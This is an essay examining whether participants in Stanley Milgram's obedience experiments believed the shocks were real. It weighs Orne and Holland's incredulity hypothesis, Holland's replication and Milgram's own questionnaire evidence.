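# Did Milgram's participants believe the shocks were real?

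## The experiment, and what "believing in the shocks" can mean

Between August 1961 and May 1962, the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran a series of experiments on obedience, nearly all of them at Yale University. A man in a technician's coat told ordinary adults to give a stranger an electric shock each time he answered a question wrongly, and to make each shock stronger than the last. The shocks were fake and the stranger was an accomplice. In the best-known versions, close to two-thirds of the participants continued to the strongest shock, long after the stranger had begun to protest. Milgram concluded that ordinary people will do terrible things to someone when an authority they regard as legitimate tells them to.

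Psychologists have argued about the experiments ever since. Some objected that Milgram deceived his participants and caused many of them severe distress. Others doubted that the deception had worked. Martin Orne and Charles Holland argued in 1968 that participants had sensed that no one was getting hurt. The incredulity hypothesis is the claim that participants generally did not believe they were giving real shocks. If it is right, the people who pressed the last switch were humouring a scientist, and we can infer little from their behaviour about people who really do harm under orders.

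### What happened in the laboratory

Milgram avoided Yale students, who might have heard about the experiment from one another, and looked for volunteers in the town. According to *Obedience to Authority* (1974), his book on the experiments, his newspaper advertisement asked people of all occupations to join a study of memory and learning, and offered $4 plus 50 cents carfare for an hour. Only 296 people replied, so he also wrote to several thousand more whose names he took from the telephone directory. For the first study he published, he used 40 men between 20 and 50, among them postal clerks, high school teachers, salesmen, engineers and labourers.

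Each session involved three people. The experimenter, who gave the orders, was played by a 31-year-old biology teacher with a stern manner and a grey coat. The learner, who posed as a second volunteer, was a 47-year-old accountant whom most observers found mild-mannered and likable. The real participant drew a slip from a hat and always became the teacher, because both slips were marked "Teacher". He then watched the experimenter strap the learner into a chair in the next room and fix an electrode to his wrist, with paste "to avoid blisters and burns". When the learner asked about the shocks, the experimenter replied that they could be extremely painful but would cause "no permanent tissue damage". This assurance is important in the later dispute.

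Back in the main room, the teacher sat at a shock generator with 30 switches, running from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. The labels under them went from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock", and the last two switches were marked only "XXX". Milgram had originally meant to use the word "LETHAL" there, according to an article in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society. Each press lit a red lamp, set off a buzzer and moved the needle on a dial. To convince the teacher that the machine worked, the experimenter gave him a 45-volt shock on the wrist, the only real shock in the procedure (Gibson, 2019, *The Obedience Experiments*).

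The teacher read out word pairs such as "blue box", then tested the learner by giving him "blue" and four words to choose from. The learner answered by pressing a button, following a fixed schedule of about three wrong answers to each right one. For every wrong answer the teacher had to announce the next voltage up and press the switch.

In the first published study the learner made no sound until 300 volts, when he pounded on the wall. He pounded again at 315 volts, and after that the teacher heard nothing more from him and got no more answers. In most later versions the teacher heard a taped voice through the wall:

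- at 75 volts, a grunt;
- at 120, a shout that the shocks were becoming painful;
- at 150, a demand to get out of the experiment;
- at 180, a cry that he could not stand the pain;
- at 270, an agonised scream;
- at 300, a refusal to give any more answers;
- after 330, silence.

The experimenter told the teacher to treat silence as a wrong answer and carry on.

When a teacher balked, the experimenter used four standard prods in order. He began with "Please continue" or "Please go on". If that failed he said, "The experiment requires that you continue", then "It is absolutely essential that you continue", and finally "You have no other choice, you must go on." He started the sequence again with each new refusal. He also had two special prods. If a teacher worried about injury, he repeated that there was no permanent tissue damage. If a teacher pointed out that the learner wanted to stop, he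 replied that they had to go on "whether the learner likes it or not". He did not always keep to this script. Gibson's *Standardization and the Obedience Experiments* describes three sessions in which he responded to a refusal by leaving the room, apparently to speak to the learner.

A session ended when the teacher still refused after the fourth prod, or when he had pressed the 450-volt switch three times. Milgram counted anyone who reached 450 volts as obedient and everyone else as defiant. The rule is blunt, since it counted a man who quit at 375 volts as defiant but a man who argued, sweated and begged the experimenter to check on the learner as obedient if he kept pressing to 450.

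### How many obeyed

Before he published, Milgram described the set-up to 14 Yale seniors studying psychology and asked how many people in a hundred would go to the end. Their average guess was 1.2. In *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, Milgram (1963) reported that 26 of the 40 men did. Nobody stopped before 300 volts. Of the 14 who defied the experimenter, five stopped there, four stopped after one more shock, and the one who went furthest stopped at 375 volts.

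Milgram then varied the set-up, over and over. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, used his notes in the Yale archive to list all 23 conditions that he ran, 18 of which appear in the 1974 book. These are the counts that writers on belief come back to most, with a few others to show the spread:

| Condition | Obedient |
|---|---|
| Learner in the next room, pounds on the wall at 300 volts | 26 of 40 (65%) |
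| Learner in the next room, voice protests | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Teacher holds the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Voice protests, and the learner mentions heart trouble | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| Experimenter leaves and gives orders by telephone | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
| Learner is a friend or relative of the teacher | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Teacher chooses the shock level himself | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |
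| Teacher reads the words, an accomplice presses the switches | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |

The famous 65% (26 of 40) comes from one of 23 conditions, though the heart-trouble version and the only condition with women as teachers had the same result. In the 21 conditions where obeying meant going to 450 volts, Haslam and colleagues found that 43.6% of 740 people did so. The condition with friends and relatives was not published in Milgram's lifetime, and Russell (2024), in *Stanley Milgram's Obedience Studies*, suspects that he feared how critics of his ethics would react.

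Obedience fell from 65% to 30% as the learner was brought closer, and there are two possible explanations. Milgram thought that a visible victim arouses more empathy and is harder to put out of mind. But it is also harder to suspect a hoax when the learner is screaming a few feet away, or when the teacher has to force the learner's hand onto the plate, as the experimenter ordered from 150 volts on. The closer versions may therefore have produced less obedience because they were more convincing, as the incredulity hypothesis implies. We cannot tell from the obedience rates alone which explanation is right. The pilot studies leave the same doubt. When the learner made no protest, Milgram found that virtually everyone went to the end of the board, either because the teachers were indifferent to the labels or because they did not take them literally.

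### The agentic state

Milgram settled on a general explanation only in the 1974 book. He argued that a person who enters a hierarchy moves into an "agentic state", in which he stops seeing himself as acting on his own purposes and sees himself as the instrument of whoever is above him. He still has a conscience, but applies it to how well he is doing what the authority expects. According to Milgram, participants who were asked why they had gone on typically replied, "I was just doing what I was told." Politeness, the promise to help and the awkwardness of walking out bind the teacher to the experimenter. The learner's cries and the teacher's own values put him under strain, and he breaks off once the strain outweighs whatever is binding him. The direct evidence for this is rather weak. In four of the conditions participants divided responsibility for the shocks on a dial, and the defiant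 ones more often gave themselves the largest share. Gibson notes that Milgram urged caution about these answers because people gave them after the fact, and a man who has just gone to 450 volts has an obvious motive for blaming the experimenter.

The theory also assumes that the teacher believes the shocks are real. A teacher who thinks the learner is acting feels little strain over the learner and has no guilt to shift to the experimenter.

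### Four things a teacher could believe

A participant who "believed in the shocks" may have believed one or more of four things: that current reached the learner (delivery), that it hurt him (pain), that it could injure or kill him (danger), or that the experimenter would let serious harm happen (permitted harm). Later writers often don't distinguish these beliefs, and treat evidence for one as evidence for the others.

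Suppose a 45-year-old postal clerk answers the advertisement. He has felt a 45-volt shock on his own wrist and has no reason to doubt that the machine shocks the learner too. When the learner shouts, the clerk believes the man is in pain, and he hates it. But the experimenter has said there will be no tissue damage and looks unworried, and Yale is a serious place. Before signing a form, the clerk also heard that the project "is not dangerous", a line Russell quotes from Milgram's instructions to the experimenter. He reasons that the labels can't mean quite what they appear to mean, and that the experimenter would stop if the learner were in real trouble. So he presses the last switch three times, sweating. He is sure that the learner is getting shocks and that they hurt, but he doesn't believe that they are dangerous or that the experimenter would allow harm.

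The clerk is a counterexample to the incredulity hypothesis, because he thought the shocks were real. But he is a poor model of the people whose behavior Milgram wanted to explain. Milgram compared his participants' excuses with those of the defendants at Nuremberg, and nobody who worked at a death camp could suppose that the people in charge would step in before anyone came to harm. The clerk was still wrong to go on hurting a man who had asked to leave, but that is a different wrong from killing someone on a superior's orders.

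Milgram already thought in 1963 that many teachers believed the shocks would hurt the learner but not endanger him, and that this was one reason they went on. In his first paper, he listed features that help to explain the high obedience. One was the assurance that the shocks were "painful but not dangerous", from which he inferred that participants thought of the learner's discomfort as momentary. Another was Yale's reputation, which let them presume the staff were competent.

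The learner's heart trouble should have made the teachers more afraid that the shocks were dangerous. He mentioned it while the experimenter was strapping him in, and complained about his heart again at 150 and 195 volts. Obedience did not fall, as 26 of 40 teachers obeyed, compared with 25 of 40 when the learner did not mention his heart. This result is consistent with either of two explanations. The teachers may have believed in the danger and obeyed anyway, or they may have accepted the experimenter's answer that the shocks were painful but not dangerous.

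Some people refused by disputing that answer. An electrical engineer to whom Milgram gave the pseudonym Jan Rensaleer told the experimenter, "I know what shocks do to you", and stopped. A professor of Old Testament said he did not see why the experiment should come before "this person's life", and when the experimenter repeated the line about tissue damage, the professor called it an opinion. Gibson, who discusses both exchanges, warns against inferring beliefs from such remarks, since someone who wants to leave will use whatever argument works. The remarks therefore don't establish that defiant teachers believed in danger and obedient ones did not. Other refusals did not separate pain from harm. One woman who had defied the experimenter rated her last shock as extremely painful and, Milgram recounts in *The Perils of Obedience*, repeated that she did not want to be "responsible for any harm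 to him".

The same distinction applies to what the staff told participants afterwards. Milgram wrote that everyone learned, at the very least, that the victim "had not received dangerous electric shocks". A participant told only this could still believe the shocks were real and painful, and Russell reports that most participants went home still thinking they had given real shocks.

### What the pain ratings measured

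The 1963 paper has one piece of numerical evidence about belief. After the session, but before the friendly reconciliation with the learner, the staff asked participants how painful the last few shocks had been to him, on a 14-point scale from "Not at all painful" to "Extremely painful". The most common answer was 14 and the mean was 13.42. If all 40 men answered, their ratings were only about 23 points below the maximum in total, so at most one man can have chosen "Not at all painful". Milgram took these ratings to support his statement that, "with few exceptions", participants were convinced they were giving another person extremely painful shocks. He did not say how many exceptions there were.

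The ratings measure belief in pain and only indirectly measure belief that shocks were delivered, because the question referred to "shocks that you administered" and the scale had no option for a man who thought there had been none. Someone with private doubts could tick 14 because that was how the learner had sounded, or because he did not want to admit that he had seen through a Yale professor's experiment. The staff did not ask about danger or permitted harm in that question, and the postal clerk would have ticked 14 truthfully.

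Milgram saw many participants sweat, tremble and stutter, and 14 of the 40 laughed nervously. These reactions are harder to explain as politeness. They are good evidence that the men thought something bad was happening in the next room, but the men could have trembled at causing pain without expecting the learner to die. The questionnaire Milgram sent out later does not separate these beliefs much better. *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (Perry, Brannigan and colleagues, 2019) uses a measure of whether participants thought the learner was getting painful shocks. This combines the belief that the shocks were delivered with the belief that they were painful, and leaves out whether participants thought they were dangerous.

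## Orne and Holland's case that participants sensed no one was hurt, 1962 to 1968

The incredulity hypothesis grew out of research on hypnosis. Martin Orne, a psychiatrist at Harvard Medical School, wanted to know whether a hypnotist has more control over people than an ordinary experimenter does. He needed a task that unhypnotized volunteers would refuse or soon abandon, to see whether hypnosis would keep them at it, but he could not find one.

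### Demand characteristics

Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, described how his group tried to bore people into quitting. An experimenter gave each volunteer about 2,000 sheets of random digits and asked him to add every pair of neighbouring numbers, 224 sums to a sheet. He took the volunteer's watch and said he would come back eventually. The experimenter gave up first, after five and a half hours. Orne's group then made the task pointless as well. After each sheet, the volunteer drew a card for his next instruction, and every card told him to tear up the sheet he had just finished into at least 32 pieces and start another. People still continued for several hours, with few mistakes and little sign of annoyance. Afterwards they said it must have been an endurance test or something similar.

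The groups here had only three or four people each, and Orne called the work highly informal, but he saw the same thing with smaller requests. He asked some acquaintances to do him a favour, and when they agreed and he told them to do five push-ups, they asked "Why?" Others, who had agreed to take part in a brief experiment and were given the same instruction, asked "Where?"

Orne argued that agreeing to be in an experiment changes what people will accept. A volunteer expects odd requests and assumes that the experimenter has a good reason for them. He also tends to want the study to succeed, and Orne noticed that people often asked at the end, "Did I ruin the experiment?" So the volunteer tries to work out what the experiment is about and how he can help, using cues from campus rumours, the wording of the advertisement, the experimenter's manner, the laboratory, and above all the procedure.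 Orne called the sum of these cues the demand characteristics of the experiment. For example, someone who takes the same attitude test before and after watching a film can guess that the experimenter expects his answers to change.

People will even treat accidents as part of an experiment's design. In *Communication by the total experimental situation*, Orne (1973) retold a sleep researcher's story about a volunteer who lay awake into the early hours but said he was fine whenever the researcher asked. When the researcher came in and said that something must be bothering him, the man asked whether the mouse in his bed was part of the experiment.

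Orne also ran a controlled experiment. Other researchers had reported that people cut off from sights and sounds suffered hallucinations and other disturbances, and he suspected that the release forms and the red "panic button" caused some of this. To test this, he and a colleague put volunteers in a quiet, well-lit room for four hours with comfortable chairs, ice water and a sandwich. One group signed the forms and had the button. The experimenters told the other group, which had ten people, that they were only controls, and gave them no button. The groups differed in the direction Orne had predicted on 13 of 14 measures, and six of the differences were significant at a lenient 10% level.

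Orne pointed out that cues obvious to psychology undergraduates may mean nothing to soldiers. Much of his evidence came from students, one of whom told him, "Psychologists always lie!" Milgram avoided Yale students and recruited townspeople from New Haven, such as postal clerks. We can't assume they were as suspicious as Orne's students.

### The pact of ignorance

Orne thought that asking participants afterwards often fails to show whether a deception worked, because neither they nor the experimenter want it to come out that it failed. His example was a repeat of Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which accomplices give wrong answers about the lengths of lines and the one real participant has to agree with them or trust his own eyes. At the end the experimenter says, "You didn't realize that the other fellows were confederates, did you?" and the participant says no. If he had admitted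 that he knew, the experimenter would have had to throw out the participant's results and find someone else, and the participant would have wasted his afternoon. Orne called this the pact of ignorance. He later added that a participant who admits his disbelief comes close to calling the experimenter a liar (Orne, 1969, *Demand characteristics and the concept of quasi-controls*).

Orne recommended that the interviewer begin with an open question about what the experiment was for, refuse to accept "I don't know", and ask about specifics only much later. Ideally, the interviewer would be someone other than the experimenter. By this standard, Milgram's pain ratings are weak evidence that participants believed the shocks were real, since the question presupposed that they were.

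A casual interview will miss real suspicion, but a persistent one may pick up suspicion that came too late to matter. Orne noted in 1969 that a participant may catch on only at the very end, or while the interviewer is questioning him, and then report an awareness that had little or no effect on what he did. Such late suspicion is the main concern with the evidence that Orne and Holland used against Milgram.

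### Snakes and acid in Sydney

Before anyone applied these ideas to Milgram, Orne tested how far people would trust an experimenter when the task looked dangerous. Two earlier researchers had claimed that hypnosis could make people handle rattlesnakes and throw acid, acts that the same people, or others like them, recoiled from when awake. Orne thought the comparison was unfair because the researchers had put the hypnotised people under strong pressure but had only asked the waking ones whether they would be willing.

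Orne and Evans repeated the procedure with better controls at the University of Sydney in 1960 and reported the work in *Social control in the psychological experiment* (1965). The volunteer sat in front of a wooden box with a window and first took out harmless things, including a coin, a lizard and a small green snake. He was then ordered to pick up a red-bellied black snake, whose bite can kill. Next he was ordered to take a half-penny out of a beaker of fuming nitric acid with his bare hand, after watching the acid eat at it for about a minute. Finally, he was ordered to throw the acid in an assistant's face. The experimenters had silently lowered a sheet of glass in front of the snake, had soapy water ready for the volunteer's hand, and swapped the acid for a harmless coloured liquid before the last order.

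The most important comparison was with people who could not be hypnotised, whom Evans told to pretend to be hypnotised. Orne gave the orders without knowing who was pretending. If the pretenders did everything the hypnotised people did, the experiment could not show that hypnosis caused the behaviour.

| Group of six | What they did |
|---|---|
| Hypnotised, ordered | Five obeyed all three orders. The sixth became upset at the harmless lizard and did not go on. |
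| Pretending to be hypnotised, ordered | All six obeyed all three orders. |
| Awake, ordered | Five carried out both acid tasks, but two of these refused the snake. |
| Awake, asked whether they would | Three reached for the snake, and one did the acid tasks. |

Orne also showed the tasks to colleagues on the faculty. None of them would even take the coin out of the acid.

In interviews afterwards, nearly all the volunteers who had obeyed said they had felt quite safe because responsible scientists were running the experiment. They variously thought that the snake had no venom or no fangs, that the assistant would duck, or that the liquid was not acid, which some believed even as they put their fingers in it. One volunteer thought the assistant was not there at all and that he was looking at an illusion made with mirrors.

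These groups are small, and Orne and Evans admitted that they had pressed some of the waking volunteers harder than they had meant to. Even so, this is good evidence that people trust experimenters with their safety. Callousness might explain why a man would throw acid at someone else, but not why he would put his own hand in it. The evidence also suggests why Milgram's Yale seniors predicted so badly how many teachers would go to 450 volts. Like Orne's colleagues, they were looking at the act from outside and saw only that it was dangerous.

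One big difference from Milgram's laboratory is that nobody in Sydney screamed. The volunteers had to trust that a single quick act would do no harm, whereas Milgram's teachers had to keep trusting as they pressed each switch and the learner gave every sign of being hurt.

### The argument of 1968

Charles Holland repeated Milgram's experiment for his 1967 doctoral dissertation at the University of Connecticut, and by 1968 he and Orne were colleagues in Philadelphia. In *On the Ecological Validity of Laboratory Deceptions*, Orne and Holland (1968) accepted that Milgram had run and recorded his experiments carefully. They objected on grounds of ecological validity, which is how far behaviour in an experiment supports conclusions about behaviour outside it. Milgram's conclusion about obedience follows only if the teachers thought there was a victim.

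Orne and Holland first argued that a volunteer in a psychology experiment expects to hear less than the whole truth, and will go by the procedure if it doesn't fit the explanation. Milgram's teachers were told that the study was about punishment and memory. But the experimenter could have read out the word pairs and pressed the switches himself, without a second volunteer, and a teacher with some scientific training might wonder why anyone would let an untrained stranger administer the shocks. Orne and Holland thought that this alone would lead some teachers to guess that they, and not the learner, were the people under study.

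The experimenter's behaviour was a stronger clue. He presented the study as a simple one and did not claim that anything important depended on it. When the learner screamed and demanded to be let out, he stayed calm, took notes and told the teacher to continue. Most people believe that scientists are reasonable, and a reasonable man would not let someone suffer like that for a small finding about memory. So a sensible teacher should infer that the learner is not suffering. Milgram thought the experimenter's calm conveyed authority, but Orne and Holland thought the teacher could just as well take it as a sign that no one was being hurt.

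Orne and Holland compared the teacher to an audience volunteer at a magic show. The magician straps one volunteer into a guillotine, shows that the blade will split a cabbage, and asks a second volunteer to release the blade. The second volunteer may laugh nervously, but he releases it, knowing that everything will be all right. No one would conclude from the trick that ordinary people are willing to behead a stranger.

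Orne and Holland thought obedience fell as the learner came closer because a good actor is more convincing at close range, whereas Milgram had pointed to empathy. Hearing the learner's voice through the wall had hardly lowered obedience, and they suspected this was partly because his behaviour was unconvincing. He screamed when a shock came, then sat quietly and went on cooperating with the test.

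Orne and Holland read another of Milgram's results in the same way. Obedience fell when he moved the experiment from Yale to a rented office in Bridgeport, Connecticut, with no visible link to a major university. On their account, an experimenter's calm reassured participants less in a shabby office. Milgram could reply that the experimenter had less authority there, and the obedience rates don't show which explanation is right.

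Orne and Holland's most general argument was that a volunteer knows no experimenter could really ask him to do the things he would never do. If an experimenter orders him to seriously injure someone, and clearly means it, he can therefore infer that no injury will follow. They illustrated this with a demonstration that the French psychologist Pierre Janet reported in 1889. A hypnotised woman stabbed people with rubber daggers and put "poison" in their tea before an audience of jurists and doctors. When the guests had gone, some students told her that she was alone and should undress for a bath. Undressing, unlike the murders, would have been real, and she woke at once, greatly disturbed.

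If the paradox holds, researchers cannot study obedience to seriously harmful orders in a laboratory when participants know they are in one. Orne and Holland accepted this and called for experiments that participants would not recognise as experiments.

They also considered the objection that a wicked scientist could exploit this trust to get volunteers to do real harm. They agreed, but replied that a doctor could also poison a patient who takes the pills he prescribes, and we don't call the patient a fool for taking them, since nobody could live in a complex society without this kind of trust. I don't think the comparison works, because the patient has no sign that anything is wrong with his pills, while the teacher hears a man shouting that he is in pain and wants to leave. Trusting the scientist despite that evidence is closer to what worried Milgram.

 

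Orne and Holland's last piece of evidence was the learner's heart trouble. They found it hard to imagine anyone continuing to shock a man who had complained of chest pain and then passed out. They wrote that if another investigator had reported such a result, his colleagues might have taken it for a practical joke. Since Milgram did report it, they concluded that his teachers had not believed in the heart trouble, and that this cast doubt on the deception in all his other versions too.

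This step assumes what Orne and Holland needed to prove. Milgram claimed that people will go on shocking a man in that condition if an authority tells them to, so Orne and Holland could not infer disbelief from the fact that the teachers went on. As they used it, the argument also fit any obedience rate, because when obedience fell they said that the teachers had begun to believe, and when it stayed high they said that the teachers had not. They needed evidence about belief that did not come from the obedience rates.

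### Holland's three groups

Holland's dissertation was the only such evidence Orne and Holland had from a repeat of Milgram's own procedure. They described it in a few paragraphs, without giving the group sizes or obedience rates.

Holland first tried to copy the version in which the learner refuses to answer after 300 volts. In pilot sessions, participants told him afterwards that they had been certain the learner had escaped or been released, so Holland added moans and groans after each substantial shock. A teacher who thinks the learner has got loose must have believed until then that someone was in the chair. A single question at the end about whether he believed in the shocks can't show that he believed at 300 volts but no longer did at 450.

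In the main study Holland compared three groups:

- One group went through Milgram's procedure, with the added groans.
- Holland's first experimenter warned a second group that there would be something "fishy" about the experiment, and asked them not to let on and to act like ordinary participants.
- He told a third group that the real shocks were only a tenth as strong as the labels on the machine.

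Obedience did not differ significantly between the three groups. People in all three showed signs of severe anxiety, and a second experimenter, who did not know which group anyone belonged to, did no better than chance at guessing. When Holland questioned the ordinary participants carefully afterwards, three-quarters said they had not really believed the deception. Much of the distress also turned out to be deliberate, because participants felt the situation called for it.

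The three-quarters figure is the most damaging to Milgram, but also the least secure. Careful questioning can create the suspicion it is meant to detect. A man who has just shocked a groaning stranger up to 450 volts also has a reason to say he knew all along that it was fake. This would inflate reports of suspicion, whereas the pact of ignorance would reduce them. It also isn't clear what these participants disbelieved. The deception included the memory study, the drawing of lots and the learner's status as a volunteer, as well as the shocks. Someone could see through the cover story and still think that the man next door was in pain. Milgram's reply to Orne and Holland relied on his own questionnaire, which gave very different results.

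The equal obedience has more than one possible explanation. Orne argued in 1973 that if people who know about a deception behave just like people who haven't been told, then "in the absence of other data" it may be best to assume that the second group saw through it too. But he had warned in 1969 that comparison groups of this kind can never prove that demand characteristics caused a result, only that they could have. Holland's ordinary participants may have obeyed because they had guessed the truth. Or they may have believed in the shocks and obeyed for the reasons Milgram gave, while the informed groups obeyed because they had nothing to worry about.

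The result also does not show that belief makes no difference to obedience. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 75% of disbelievers go to 450 volts but only 35% of believers do. If three-quarters of the ordinary group disbelieved, about 65% of that group would obey, compared with 75% of a group in which everyone disbelieved. Holland would have needed more than 300 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting that ten-point gap, even though belief in this example cuts obedience by more than half.

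If, on the other hand, belief makes no difference to obedience, then disbelief can't explain Milgram's high obedience. The rereading of the closer versions also fails, since it depends on teachers obeying less when they believe more. Orne and Holland came close to this problem when they wrote that believers and disbelievers do not necessarily act differently, meaning that we can't infer what a teacher believed from how he acted. This is a serious problem for Milgram, but it also limits his critics, because they inferred disbelief from obedience.

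### Distress without belief

Apart from the pain ratings, Milgram's best evidence that his teachers believed the shocks were real was their sweating and trembling. Holland's second experimenter watched the participants but could not tell those his colleague had tipped off from those who knew nothing. Visible distress is therefore poor evidence of what a teacher believes.

Holland's colleague had asked the "fishy" group to act like ordinary participants, so their performance shows that people can fake distress well enough to fool an experimenter, but not whether they do so without being asked. Sweating is also hard to produce at will.

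But people can be genuinely distressed by something they don't believe is real. Orne (1970), in *Hypnosis, Motivation, and the Ecological Validity of the Psychological Experiment*, compared taking part in an experiment to having a good cry at a sad film, when the tears are real but the viewer knows that nobody has died. The Sydney volunteers reported strong emotional reactions to the acid and the snake even though they were convinced they were safe. A teacher could likewise have trembled at the screams without thinking the learner was in danger, or even in pain.

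### Which belief the argument attacks

Orne and Holland described different kinds of disbelief without distinguishing them. In some passages, the teacher senses that no one is "actually being hurt", meaning that the learner feels no pain. In others, he thinks the situation is "essentially safe", meaning that the shocks could be painful but not dangerous. The guillotine comparison suggests that he thinks the whole apparatus is a prop and the learner gets no shocks.

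Orne and Holland's evidence supports the claim that participants saw no danger much better than it supports the rest of their case. The paradox is about orders that would lead to serious harm. The Sydney volunteers thought that someone had taken precautions, just as the postal clerk trusted that no harm would be allowed. The experimenter's calm fits this belief as well as it fits a hoax, since a scientist who knows that the shocks are painful but harmless has no reason to look alarmed.

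It was also plausible that a respectable psychologist might cause a volunteer pain. Orne and Evans themselves cited work in which volunteers accepted extremely high levels of electric shock at an experimenter's request. Orne and Holland described an unwritten agreement in which the experimenter promises the volunteer that no harm will come to him but warns that he might have to put up with some temporary inconvenience. This is close to Milgram's "painful, but no permanent tissue damage".

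People in Holland's third group had reason to think that the learner was getting real shocks, possibly unpleasant ones, but no reason to think that he was in danger. A tenth of 450 volts is 45 volts, which is what Milgram's experimenter said the sample shock was, and Orne and Holland called that shock extremely uncomfortable. If the third group obeyed about as often as the ordinary participants, the ordinary participants may have believed the same thing.

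The rest of the 1968 argument is a hypothesis by Orne's own standard. He wrote in 1973 that colleagues, however senior, can never settle how participants see an experiment, and that a critic who blames demand characteristics is making a claim about what participants perceived, which someone has to test. One test he proposed was to describe a procedure to fresh volunteers and ask them to behave as though they had been through it. Don Mixon later did something similar by having people act out Milgram's experiment. Orne also objected when others used his work to argue for giving up experiments altogether. In *This Week's Citation Classic* (1979), he described every study as two experiments, the one the investigator intends and the one the participant perceives, and said that researchers must find out empirically how close they are.

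The hypothesis depends on the teacher seeing the memory study as too trivial to justify anyone's suffering, which is hard to reconcile with Orne's earlier findings. In 1962 he had argued that volunteers assume whatever they are doing in an experiment is important, and think that its purpose justifies the discomfort. His volunteers found a purpose in tearing up their arithmetic. A teacher at Yale could surely have found one in a study of memory, and continued for its sake while believing that the learner was in pain.

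## Milgram's reply and his questionnaire on belief, 1962 to 1974

Milgram answered Orne and Holland in a 1972 essay, "Interpreting Obedience: Error and Evidence", and reworked the answer for a chapter on method in *Obedience to Authority* (1974). He agreed that it mattered whether the teachers thought they were hurting the learner, and Russell notes that he called this belief "critical". But he maintained that most of his participants had it.

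Milgram had worried about disbelief before his critics did. In November 1960 his students ran a pilot study in which 60% of the participants went to the end. The generator looked fake and the students were poor actors, so Milgram suspected that some people had finished only because they didn't believe anyone was in pain. He then built a machine that could fool electrical engineers, chose his actors carefully and added the 45-volt sample shock. If disbelief had caused much of the obedience in the pilot, these changes should have reduced obedience, but 65% obeyed in the first official experiment. This is only weak evidence against Orne and Holland, because Milgram had also put a solid wall between teacher and learner, which may have made it easier to obey. In the pilot the teachers could see the learner through a translucent screen, and some had looked away from him as they pressed the switch.

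### The argument from distress

Milgram's first evidence was the tension that his observers had described, filmed and measured. Milgram (1963) had written of a businessman who became a "twitching, stuttering wreck" within 20 minutes. Someone who thought the shocks were fake would have had no obvious reason to get into that state.

The philosopher Steven Patten objected in 1977 that a participant could disbelieve and still tremble, as long as he had some suspicion that the suffering was real. Pigden and Gillet, in *Milgram, Method and Morality*, reply that this is possible but isn't what one would expect. But Don Mixon, a psychologist who also criticised Milgram, attributed the participants' extreme reactions to "the fact that they cannot be certain", in a passage reproduced in *Stanley Milgram's Obedience to Authority "Relationship" Condition*. He thought they were torn between what they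 saw and heard, which indicated that they were doing serious harm, and the expert's assurances and everything they knew about laboratories, which indicated that they weren't.

Mixon's account fits at least some of the participants. Gibson quotes one man who at first thought that it might not be the learner yelling, then became "kinda convinced" that it was. If Mixon is right, the participants' distress is good evidence that they weren't confident the shocks were fake, and the volunteer in Orne and Holland's guillotine trick is a poor model for the people who trembled. But the distress doesn't show whether a trembling teacher was sure the shocks were real or only afraid that they might be.

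Milgram also weakened this argument himself. In 1964 the psychologist Diana Baumrind criticized him for putting participants under such strain, and he replied that they had experienced only "momentary excitement". He kept that phrase in his 1974 book, which also cites their tension as "striking evidence" that they took the situation seriously. Patten called the change of tone "a most astonishing about-face". The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, since a reaction can be both violent and short. But Milgram had reason to play down the distress when answering Baumrind and to emphasize it when answering Orne and Holland. His 1963 account, written before either dispute, is probably more reliable.

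Some of the teachers' actions are harder to dismiss as evidence of belief than their trembling, though Milgram used them to explain how people cope with strain, not to prove that the teachers believed. Teachers controlled how long each shock lasted. Most held the switch down for about half a second, but some touched it for a tenth of that time and said afterwards that they had "asserted their humanity". Others stressed the correct answer as they read out the choices, to save the learner from the next shock. When the experimenter gave his orders by telephone, some teachers gave weaker shocks than they reported to him.

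A participant who had seen through the hoax and wanted to help the scientist would have had no reason to do any of this. The false reports are the best evidence, because the teachers were hiding what they did from the experimenter and so can't have been pretending for his benefit. They thought the learner was probably getting shocks and that stronger ones would hurt him more. We don't know how many teachers made false reports, however, and some of those who cheated by telephone later refused to continue, so the reports are weaker evidence about those who obeyed to the end.

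Patten also repeated Orne and Holland's point that the experimenter could have pressed the switches himself. Pigden and Gillet answer that most people don't expect to understand why a psychologist designed a study a certain way, and that those who see a flaw may conclude that the psychologist isn't very clever. They add that the cover story makes some sense, because a researcher might want to know how the teacher's status affects learning. This seems right, but it only shows that participants could reasonably have believed the story. Milgram had asked them whether they did.

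### How Milgram asked

Milgram sent his participants a questionnaire in 1962, after the last session. He wrote in his book that they received it about a year after taking part, which is true of the earliest participants. But the sessions ran until late May 1962, so others had far less time to forget. Most people had gone home thinking the shocks were real, but Milgram sent them a written report on the procedure and results, so they knew the learner had been an actor by the time they answered.

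Perry and colleagues later analysed 656 questionnaires for belief, according to PsyPost's *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims* (2019). Since 740 people had taken part in the conditions that ran to 450 volts, most of them must have replied, so the results don't come from a small group with unusually strong feelings about the experiment.

The questionnaire covered much more than belief. Milgram also asked people why they had volunteered, and the most common reason (17%) was curiosity about psychology experiments. When he asked how they felt about having taken part, 84% said they were glad, according to Hockenbury in *The Aftereffects of Milgram's Study*. Milgram used this figure to answer his ethical critics.

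The fourth item was the belief question. Participants had to complete a sentence about what they had thought "during the experiment" by choosing one of five options:

| What the participant chose | All | Obedient | Defiant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully believed the learner was getting painful shocks | 56.1% | 47.9% | 62.5% |
| Had some doubts, but believed he was probably getting them | 24.0% | 25.9% | 22.6% |
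| Wasn't sure whether he was getting them | 6.1% | 6.2% | 6.0% |
| Thought he was probably not getting them | 11.4% | 16.2% | 7.6% |
| Was certain he was not getting them | 2.4% | 3.8% | 1.4% |

This question is better than the pain scale because it gives participants who thought there were no shocks a clear way to say so. It also lets people express doubt without choosing between belief and disbelief. It still has faults by Orne's standards. Milgram sent it himself, so participants were telling the investigator whether his own deception had worked, and they could not describe what they had thought in their own words before they saw the options. They were also recalling a state of mind from months earlier, after learning the truth.

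### How Milgram read the answers

Milgram counted the first two options as belief. One or the other was chosen by 80.1% of all respondents and 73.8% of the obedient ones. In the book he wrote that three-quarters of the participants had acted in the belief that they were giving painful shocks, and that only a fifth had serious doubts. The one-fifth figure is right for the whole group, but three-quarters is closer to the result for obedient participants alone.

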